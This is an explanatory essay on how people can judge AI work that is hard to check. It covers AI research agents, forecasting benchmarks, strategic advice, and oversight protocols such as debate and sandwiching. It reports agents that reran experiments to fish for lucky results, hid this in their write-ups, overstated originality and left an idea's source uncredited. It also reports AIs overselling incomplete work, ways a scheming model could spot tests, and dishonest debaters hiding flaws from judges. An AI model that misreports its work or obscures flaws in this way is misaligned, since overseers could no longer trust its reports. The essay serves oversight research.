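The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, so the agents gave both similar weight. One outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

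Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. They consider it possible that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it, but they would need to include good papers to measure the reviewers' judgment.

The grading may have been biased, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, acknowledges that they are known for their views on this subject. The papers were poor enough that bias probably did not decide the outcome, but a paper with a plausible but wrong conclusion would have been a harder test for the graders. There were also only two papers, and newer models might do better, though a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol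 produced many of the same failures.

The study also shows how much time careful evaluation takes. The original authors had spent months on their questions before they graded anything, and the team spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs. That much work is practical for two papers but not for the thousands that agents could write.

### A good score and a misleading write-up

Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better training method, giving each a numerical target and 3,000 hours of GPU time (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading and 15% after adjusting for the extra time its method took. Fable's method did not improve performance.

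Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, but neither write-up made this clear. If a method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both agents recognized this. In its transcript, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were.

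The score was easy to compute, but to find out whether the new method had caused it, the researchers had to go through the transcripts and separate real gains from lucky runs. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods. The important flaws were omissions, like the ones Litvak planted, so a referee who checked each sentence might have approved the write-ups.

Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but did not mention where the idea came from.

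Kirgis and colleagues found almost the opposite behavior. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make a better story. This may be because Epoch AI's agents were working toward a numerical score that they could raise by repeating runs, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy reviewers who rewarded caution. Two small studies cannot establish this explanation, but they suggest that an agent's honesty in one kind of research is weak evidence of its honesty in another.

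### Errors that survive review

Experts found the faults in these projects by spending a lot of time on them. Bowkis and colleagues discuss faults that such scrutiny would miss. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the safety research on the next generation of AI. The plan's main product is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the next system is to secretly pursue its own goals. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it.

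Training an agent to win reviewers' approval can leave it with the errors that reviewers are worst at finding. Suppose that 90 of 100 flawed drafts have an obvious flaw and ten have a subtle one, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Nine drafts of each kind get through, so subtle flaws rise from a tenth of the flawed drafts submitted to half of those that pass. Training on the reviewers' verdicts strengthens this effect, because the agent learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch and gets no signal about the rest. The agent's work may still improve on average, since the training does remove real errors.

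Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`. If the model sees the file name, it can tell that it is being tested, so its good behavior is weak evidence that it isn't scheming. That mistake is easy to see once somebody points it out, but models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognize a test from details that a human reviewer would not think to check.

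Combining many results can also mislead, even if each paper is sound. Suppose an agent writes ten papers about a new system, and each result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would put the odds of safety at 1,024 to 1, or about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that the theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results are not evidence either way, and the chance of scheming remains 50%. The overall chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher than if the results were independent.

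Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more shared assumptions than human research, because copies of one model share the same training. Litvak's peer-review results offer some support for this. Running the same models several times on the same papers found no additional errors, while combining different systems raised the total from 71 to 93. But Son and colleagues found that o3 caught about twice as many errors in four attempts as in one, so copies of a model do not always miss the same things. Using models from different companies seems a sensible precaution, though it would not have caught the seven omissions that all of Litvak's systems missed.

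An overseer could rely on fewer papers and study them closely, which would make shared assumptions easier to find. But somebody has to choose those papers from a very large collection, and if an agent does it, the overseer has to trust the agent's judgment about which evidence matters.

### Whether iteration can correct the errors

Bowkis and colleagues accept the obvious objection that science has always contained undetected errors and has progressed anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists were wrong about the aether, but Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led physicists to abandon it. Repeated testing made up for poor individual judgment. This has worked better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

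Their answer is that correction takes time, which a safety assessment may not allow. Physicists could believe in the aether for decades without causing a disaster. If developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may learn of the error only after they have deployed it and it has done harm. They also can't deliberately put the system in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system.

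This answer is convincing for the final decision to deploy such a system, but much less so for the research before it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people can test safety methods at low risk on systems weaker than humans. The plan they criticize is meant to use this by moving to more capable systems in small steps, so that each generation of AI helps assess one only slightly stronger than itself.

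The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well evidence from one step carries over to the next. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it will carry over reliably beyond human level, partly because today's misaligned models are easy to catch. Their intentions are often visible in their written reasoning, or their behavior is obviously deceptive, which might not be true of a more capable system.

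## Strategic advice: judgments whose results come late or never

A laboratory can repeat an experiment, but a company gets only one chance to decide whether to enter a particular market in a particular year. Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a British bakery chain open shops in Portugal. To find out whether the advice was good, the directors would need four things:

1. The outcome. New shops may take five years to succeed or fail.
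2. The outcome of the option not taken. If the Portuguese shops make money, the chain might still have made more by opening the same number at home.
3. Enough similar cases to separate skill from luck. Good advice can end badly if a recession follows that nobody could have foreseen.
4. Agreement on the goal. An owner who wants to sell the company in three years and one who wants to leave it to her children can read the same accounts and disagree about whether the move succeeded.

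Waiting provides only the first of these.

### Telling skill from luck

Even if every piece of advice could be labelled right or wrong, directors would learn little from ten decisions about which of two advisers was right 60% of the time and which only 50%. The weaker adviser has a 17% chance of getting seven or more right, and the better one has a 37% chance of getting five or fewer.

Over 160 decisions, the coin-flipper gets 80 right on average and the skilled adviser 96. If the directors trust anyone who gets at least 91 right, they will wrongly trust about 5% of coin-flippers and wrongly dismiss about 19% of skilled advisers. That is a usable test, but at four major decisions a year it takes 40 years. It takes longer if the outcomes are not independent, because ten expansions that fail in the same recession provide little more evidence than one.

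An AI system could advise 160 companies in the same week, which no human consultant can do. But the same recession could hit all of them, and by the time the results came in, a newer model would probably have replaced the one that gave the advice.

Chess players also make strategic choices, such as giving up a pawn for an attack that may come twenty moves later. But every game ends in a recorded result, and both players agree on what counts as winning. Two people can play 160 ten-minute games in about 27 hours, and a chess program can return to an earlier position and try the other move. Advice about Portugal is hard to check mainly because it lacks this feedback, and much less because it concerns strategy. The feedback is hard to supply because nobody can simulate the Portuguese bread market the way a computer simulates a chessboard.

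### When an expert's judgment deserves trust

Directors who cannot test an adviser usually look for experience instead. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professional intuition is worth trusting. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying successful experts and Kahneman had spent much of his studying errors of judgment. They agreed on two conditions:

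- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen.
- The expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because infection has real early signs and a nurse soon learns whether a suspicion was correct. Some could recognize a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. People who pick stocks don't meet the first condition, because a stock's current price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

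Skill is possible even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as environments with valid cues because good moves improve the odds, even though they can still lose. Market entry may well be similar, but an adviser who sees only a handful of results in a career has little chance to learn its cues. Skill in one part of the job also may not extend to the rest. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a financial analyst who can judge how well a firm will do commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. Analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term questions, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

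People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his hunches came true. Similarly, if a consultant predicts that a product will fail and the company cuts its advertising in response, the cut may make the prediction come true.

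An adviser's confidence is a poor substitute for a track record. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even if the information is flimsy. This is a particular problem with language models, which can write a coherent case for almost any recommendation.

### Tetlock's political experts

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and decided to track how accurate experts' forecasts were. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock asked experts to rate the likelihood of each of three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth falling below 1.75%, exceeding 3.25% or landing in between. He followed 284 experts for almost 20 years.

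In Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, notes that the experts also did worse than simple rules that extended the recent past into the future. Among the experts, "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than "foxes", who combined many small and sometimes conflicting ideas.

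Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is close to impossible. The foxes' advantage suggests there is something to learn, though perhaps not much. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Collins cites, argues that Tetlock was too hard on the experts. A set of questions on which informed people disagree leaves out many that experts could answer easily, so a tie with newspaper readers on those questions does not show that the experts know nothing.

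Tetlock's method has had more influence than his verdict on experts. Pundits whose forecasts have failed can still claim that they will be "proved right later", an excuse that the Long Now Foundation lists in its summary of a talk by Tetlock. The excuse does not work if the forecast included a date and a probability.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting is the part of strategy that eventually gets known answers. The bakery's adviser could state the probability that a rival will open in Lisbon by June, or that flour will cost 10% more next year, and anyone could score the answers later. A common measure is the *Brier score*,

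(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If an adviser believes that the rival has a 70% chance of opening, the expected score for stating p is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

Stating 70% gives 0.21, hedging at 50% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is not proper because it gives 51% and 99% the same credit.

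A proper score can still create bad incentives in a contest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark full of questions that depend on who wins an election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well half the time and very badly the other half. This gives a better chance of first place than honest probabilities do, so some forecasters at the top of a leaderboard may have got there by making a risky bet that happened to succeed.

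Somebody also has to choose the questions. An adviser could predict flour prices perfectly and never ask whether people in Lisbon want British bread.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best human forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

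Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so improving AI systems were being compared with a human baseline that stayed fixed. The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where 0 is a tie.

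| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals did beat every individual bot.

These scores may be weaker evidence of independent judgment than they seem. *The Copier Line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat that price. The bakery's directors have no such price to consult, because nobody runs a betting market on their expansion.

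AI forecasters also do worse in some subjects than in others. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and in September OpenAI published its solution to Navier–Stokes. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 5% event happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor calibration.

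### The trouble with testing on past events

ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers cannot be in a model's training data. But a new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, and a question about 2030 would take years to resolve. To avoid such delays, researchers often *backtest*, which means asking a model to forecast past events as if they had not happened yet.

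Testing a model on past events can go wrong in several ways. The question itself may reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in 2025 that includes the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already knows the answer in 2025, it must be no. Search engines also leak later information. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous after the pandemic began. A model's official training cutoff is also unreliable. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), instructing models to ignore later events fails because they cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

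A small leak of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose a model with no memory of an event gives it a 60% chance, and the event happens. The forecast's Brier score, a measure of error, is 0.16. If a trace of memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, so moving halfway removes three-quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this rule in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and also show that the standard check for leaks does not work. The check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends, and better scores on older events are taken as a sign of memorization. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled after the models' training data ended. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, although they could not have memorized the answers. This happens because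 models know more about the world as it was near the end of their training.

Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester cannot separate this legitimate advantage from leaks using the scores alone. The tester also needs a comparison, such as a similar model whose training data ends before the events. The problem is at least as bad for tests of strategic advice based on famous business decisions, since a model that says Kodak should have moved faster into digital photography has already read what happened to Kodak.

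### The option not taken

Even perfect forecasts of what will happen do not show what would have happened otherwise. "There are no control groups in history", as Tetlock put it in a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation.

The directors need a *causal* forecast, one about the effect of opening in Portugal. A *conditional* forecast gives the probability that the chain will be profitable in 2030 if it opens there, and the probability if it does not. The directors are more likely to go ahead if the economy is booming, and a boom would raise profits at home too. The conditional forecast could therefore correctly give a higher probability of profit with the opening, even if the new shops lose money. Better models will not remove this problem by themselves. AI systems have also been less accurate on conditional questions. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on these than on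 ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

Researchers can score a causal forecast only if they see what happens under both options. The institute is trying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment may at least show how much less accurate AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

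Companies can sometimes create their own control group. If the bakery has 40 suitable towns on its list, it could open shops in 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare them with the other 20. This would be good evidence about opening a shop in a town like these, but little evidence about entering a new country, which the chain can do only once.

### Finding contradictions without the answer

An overseer can catch some errors without waiting for the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. At those odds, the AI should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the Democrats win, and the same for a Republican ticket. At most one ticket will pay out, so if the AI buys both, it loses at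 least 20 cents whoever wins.

The same method applies to business advice. Suppose an adviser gives a 50% chance that a rival will cut its prices, an 80% chance that the shops will lose money if it does, and a 20% chance that both will happen. The first two figures imply a 40% chance of both, so at least one of the three is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which.

When Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini gave clearly inconsistent probabilities for an event and its opposite more than half the time. Across the models, consistency on conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Some other consistency checks were almost unrelated to accuracy. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

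Passing consistency checks does not confirm that a forecast is correct. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, and a set of inaccurate forecasts would pass them all if the forecasts were consistent with each other. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did not reliably improve. So if developers trained a model to pass the checks, the checks could lose much of their value as a sign of accuracy.

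Kahneman and Klein recommend a less formal way to look for weaknesses in a plan, called the *premortem*. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, and each takes two minutes to write down why. This makes it easier for them to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

### Work that nobody can grade

Forecasts and contradictions cover only part of a strategy memo. The rest is argument, which some evidence suggests AI systems do badly. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AIs "seem to barely try at all on very hard-to-check tasks", especially conceptual work and writing that no program can test. He also finds that, on difficult tasks more generally, they oversell incomplete work and play down problems. He attributes this mainly to training that rewards the wrong things when work is hard to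 grade, though he suspects the lack of effort has partly separate causes.

This is one researcher's experience on unusually hard projects, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. A reader of a weak essay can't easily tell low effort from low ability, and Greenblatt acknowledges a similar uncertainty about many of his examples. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought similar ones would very likely persist where human experts often disagree, programs are no help and checking may be hardly easier than doing the work. The memo about Portugal fits that description well.

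Much strategic advice becomes easier to check with time. Six months after a memo arrives, some of its predictions will have come true or failed, and the decisions based on it will have revealed some of its mistakes. AI companies could ask users after six weeks which advice had worked, and train on the answers. Waiting helps with plans that have measurable results, which is a good reason to ask advisers for dated predictions. It does not help with questions that experts still dispute years later, such as whether a research program was worth pursuing. Even a user who reports that the advice worked doesn't know how the alternative would have turned out.

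Sometimes waiting for the result is too dangerous. Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute. The more directly a test measures what people care about, the more harm a failure can do. For example, the most direct test of a new drug is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. A test in a petri dish harms nobody but may not show what the drug does in a person.

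A business can usually test a decision on a small scale first. The bakery can open one shop in Lisbon before it opens thirty, and if the shop fails, the chain loses some money. Griffin argues that research on making AI more capable has similar feedback, because even a vague research idea eventually affects benchmark results or profits. Research on making a superintelligent system safe may lack such feedback because, as Bowkis and colleagues also argue, developers can't risk a catastrophe to test the system, and reviewers' approval is an unreliable substitute. If that difference persists, AI could speed up research on capabilities much more than research on safety. Griffin leaves open whether any safety research tasks have feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

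## Tests with known answers in which judging is the hard part

Researchers cannot score a judge of strategic advice until the results of that advice are known, and sometimes they never are. To test a method of oversight sooner, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge cannot simply check. Bugs planted in software and errors planted in manuscripts partly meet this need, but they test only whether a reviewer spots a particular fault. Other designs make the judge decide which of two arguments, or which piece of advice, to believe.

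### Debate and the hidden flaw

In *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who is right. The judge does not have to follow the whole argument. When one debater makes a complicated claim, the other attacks the part that looks wrong, and they move to smaller claims until one is simple enough to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The opposing debater objects to one function, then to one library call inside it, until the judge only has to check which version of the library is installed.

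Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They wanted judges who could follow an argument but could not solve the physics, so they accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They found ways to stop several kinds of cheating, such as changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement halfway through. But they could not solve what they call the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

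### Naming the false half of an argument about RSA-2048

Their simplest example is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the RSA challenge list, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does. A primality test shows that the number is composite without revealing its factors, and the debater adds a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and it implies that the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

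The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but has to say which.

To see why this is so hard, suppose that a debater could always name the false half, and consider the number 8051. Its smaller prime factor must lie between 2 and 89. The dishonest debater splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains the factor.

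| The range is split into | The honest debater names |
|---|---|
| 2–45 and 46–89 | 46–89 |
| 46–67 and 68–89 | 68–89 |
| 68–78 and 79–89 | 79–89 |
| 79–84 and 85–89 | 79–84 |
| 79–81 and 82–84 | 82–84 |
| 82–83 and 84 | 82–83 |
| 82 and 83 | 83 |

After seven answers, the debater has found the factor 83. Each answer halves the range, and the smaller factor of RSA-2048 is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 answers would be enough to find it. Anyone who could reliably name the false half could therefore factor RSA-2048, which nobody is known to be able to do.

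Guessing does not help the honest debater. If they choose a half at random each time, the debate ends after about 1,024 rounds with the dishonest debater claiming that one particular number does not divide RSA-2048. The judge can do the division and will almost certainly find that the claim is true, so the dishonest debater wins.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint that one of the two steps in the primality proof must be wrong, though it is impossible to tell which. Each debater then insists that the other has made a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

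Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the primality proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none. A judge could also read the whole proof or run the test on a computer. Barnes and Christiano use the example only to show how two debaters can both know that an argument is wrong when neither can find the error.

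### A thousand claims with one mistake

The physics debates worried the researchers more, because they found no reliable way to tell the dishonest arguments from the honest ones. The questions involved objects such as an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for such arguments, which is easiest to follow in logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. With a slightly more careful choice of statements, the debater can split each claim again. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, and the debater does not need to know which. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

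Honest arguments about physics were also long, and a mistake at any of many points would have ruined them. Barnes and Christiano give examples that already contained about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The two debaters often disagreed very little about the smallest claims. In the largest such disagreement, one was almost 100% confident and the other 96%. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point of physics, which is hard for someone chosen for knowing little physics.

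An expert may still sense which argument is wrong, because years of solving similar problems have taught them which approaches work, but a layperson can't check that intuition. Debate works best for knowledge that people can spell out as a chain of reasoning, and much expert judgment can't be spelled out that way.

These experiments are limited evidence of how common the problem is. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In a 2025 comment on a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes said it was plausible that her recipe fails for some claims. She added that the honest debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

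### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in reply, no longer requires the honest side to locate the flaw. It works roughly as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
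4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human judge can settle.

Alice earns points if Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are wrong in the other direction.

Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range of possible values for its smaller factor into four parts, each equally likely to contain it as far as anyone can tell, and claims that none of them does. Bob answers that exactly one of the four claims is false, so each has a 75% chance of being true. To keep the example short, suppose Alice then picks one part and says whether 75% is too low or too high for that claim, and somebody looks up the truth. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.25 points three times out of four and loses 0.75 points once, for an average of zero. Saying it is too high also averages zero. She can do better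 only if she knows something about where the factor is. By answering that one of the four claims is false, Bob has also rejected her claim that RSA-2048 is prime.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's average gain close to zero when she argues for something false, and that he doesn't need vastly more computation than she uses. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, but only under two assumptions:

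- **Provability.** Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her own argument.
- **Stability.** Small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

The paper's example of a stable argument is a count of studies on whether a drug works. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, ρ is 100 for a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure if no two errors occurred together.

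The guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With d levels of subclaims, it is 1/ρ^(d+1), so with four levels it is about one in a thousand for the count of studies and one in ten billion for the proof. A difference as small as the one for the proof would be unlikely to affect training.

Alice may therefore lose with a correct argument that depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. This is like refusing any program that does not obviously halt, which also excludes some programs that do halt. Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post, where the problem was to distinguish honest but fragile arguments from dishonest ones. She had not claimed that ignoring both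 would be unsafe.

The guarantees also require that Alice does not know much more than Bob. Irving confirmed in the comments that a much stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. He also agreed that the method can fail if human judges have a consistent bias, and said one reason to worry is that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

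There is little evidence yet about how the protocol works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play both roles in debates about long reading passages. The estimator stayed close to 50% on many claims even though it could read the passage, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation, but they argue that small models are only part of the explanation and that rewards that favor honesty in theory may not teach models to be honest in practice. Training failed even without obfuscated arguments, so the experiment did not show how the protocol handles them.

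*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a different defense, in which a debater can challenge the opponent to solve related problems with planted solutions. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest side could multiply two large primes of its own and ask the dishonest side which half of the range contains the smaller one. An opponent who cannot answer has no good reason to be confident about where the factors of RSA-2048 are not. The method works here because planting a factor is easy. Nobody knows how to plant solutions in every subject, and the proposal includes examples where the method fails.

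### Is x a square modulo N?

A trapdoor can also produce a question that the experimenter can answer but the judge cannot. A number x is a *square modulo N* if some whole number has a square that leaves remainder x when divided by N. In a hypothetical test, the experimenter multiplies two secret primes, p and q, and asks the judge whether x is a square modulo N = pq.

Take p = 7 and q = 11, so N = 77. The number 4 is a square modulo 77, because 2² = 4. To decide about 6, the experimenter uses the fact that a square modulo 77 must also be a square modulo 7 and modulo 11:

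- Squares leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7.
- Squares leave a remainder of 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9 when divided by 11.

Since 6 is in neither list, it is not a square modulo 77.

The judge does not know the primes but can quickly calculate the *Jacobi symbol* of x. For numbers that share no factor with N, this is the product of two signs, one for each prime. The sign is +1 if x is a square modulo that prime and −1 if it is not. A product of −1 proves x is not a square modulo N. For 4 the product is (+1)(+1) = +1, and for 6 it is (−1)(−1) = +1, so the judge cannot tell from the symbol that only 4 is a square. Of the 60 numbers below 77 that share no factor with it, 30 have a Jacobi symbol of +1, and half of those are squares.

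If N = 77, the judge could square every number modulo N and check whether the given number appears among the results. If N has 617 digits, no known practical method that avoids factoring N does better than guessing. The experimenter can still produce as many questions as needed, by squaring a random number modulo N for a "yes" and by drawing random numbers until one is a non-square modulo both prime factors of N for a "no".

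This test makes judging the hard part and has a perfect answer key, but it gives the judge nothing to reason about. An adviser who says "yes" can show a number whose square leaves the right remainder, and an adviser who says "no" can reveal p and q. The judge could confirm either answer with a calculation. An adviser who does neither can only sound confident. The judge has no partial evidence to weigh or assumptions to question, as they would with a research paper or a business plan.

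Once N is too long to factor, the judge is right half the time whether N has 617 digits or 6,170, so adding digits does not produce progressively harder judgments. At most, the test could measure how much a judge defers to an adviser. If the adviser is wrong half the time and gives no evidence, a judge who agrees with 80% of its answers is simply trusting it.

An interactive proof, like the one for two networks, would let the judge verify the adviser's answer. To check the claim that 6 is not a square modulo 77, the judge chooses a random r that shares no factor with 77, tosses a coin to pick either r² or 6r², sends the adviser its remainder modulo 77, and asks which one it sent. If the claim is true, an adviser who knows the primes can always tell. If 6 were a square, both remainders would look like random squares, and the adviser would be right only half the time. After 20 rounds, the judge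 would accept a false claim about once in a million attempts.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to a person checking a single model's answer. The person accepts the answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. Arithmetic guarantees that limit for the coin toss, but somebody has to establish it for human judgment. The limit must also hold even though the model's earlier answers can influence which questions come next.

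### Sandwiching a model between non-experts and experts

In *sandwiching*, non-experts supervise a model on questions that they can't answer well but experts can. The experts' answers then show whether the supervision worked. The method is called sandwiching because the model's knowledge lies between that of the two groups. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trace the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra and describe it as a way to test any method of scalable oversight.

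Many early experiments created the gap in knowledge artificially by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read a short story. The judge then had to answer questions about it from the debaters' arguments and quotations. Researchers usually compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in an experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Debate did better when the story was hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training could improve the results further.

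Hiding the story from the judge creates an unusual kind of difficulty, because the judge could answer most of the questions by reading it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from finding the right passage rather than from better judgment.

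### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

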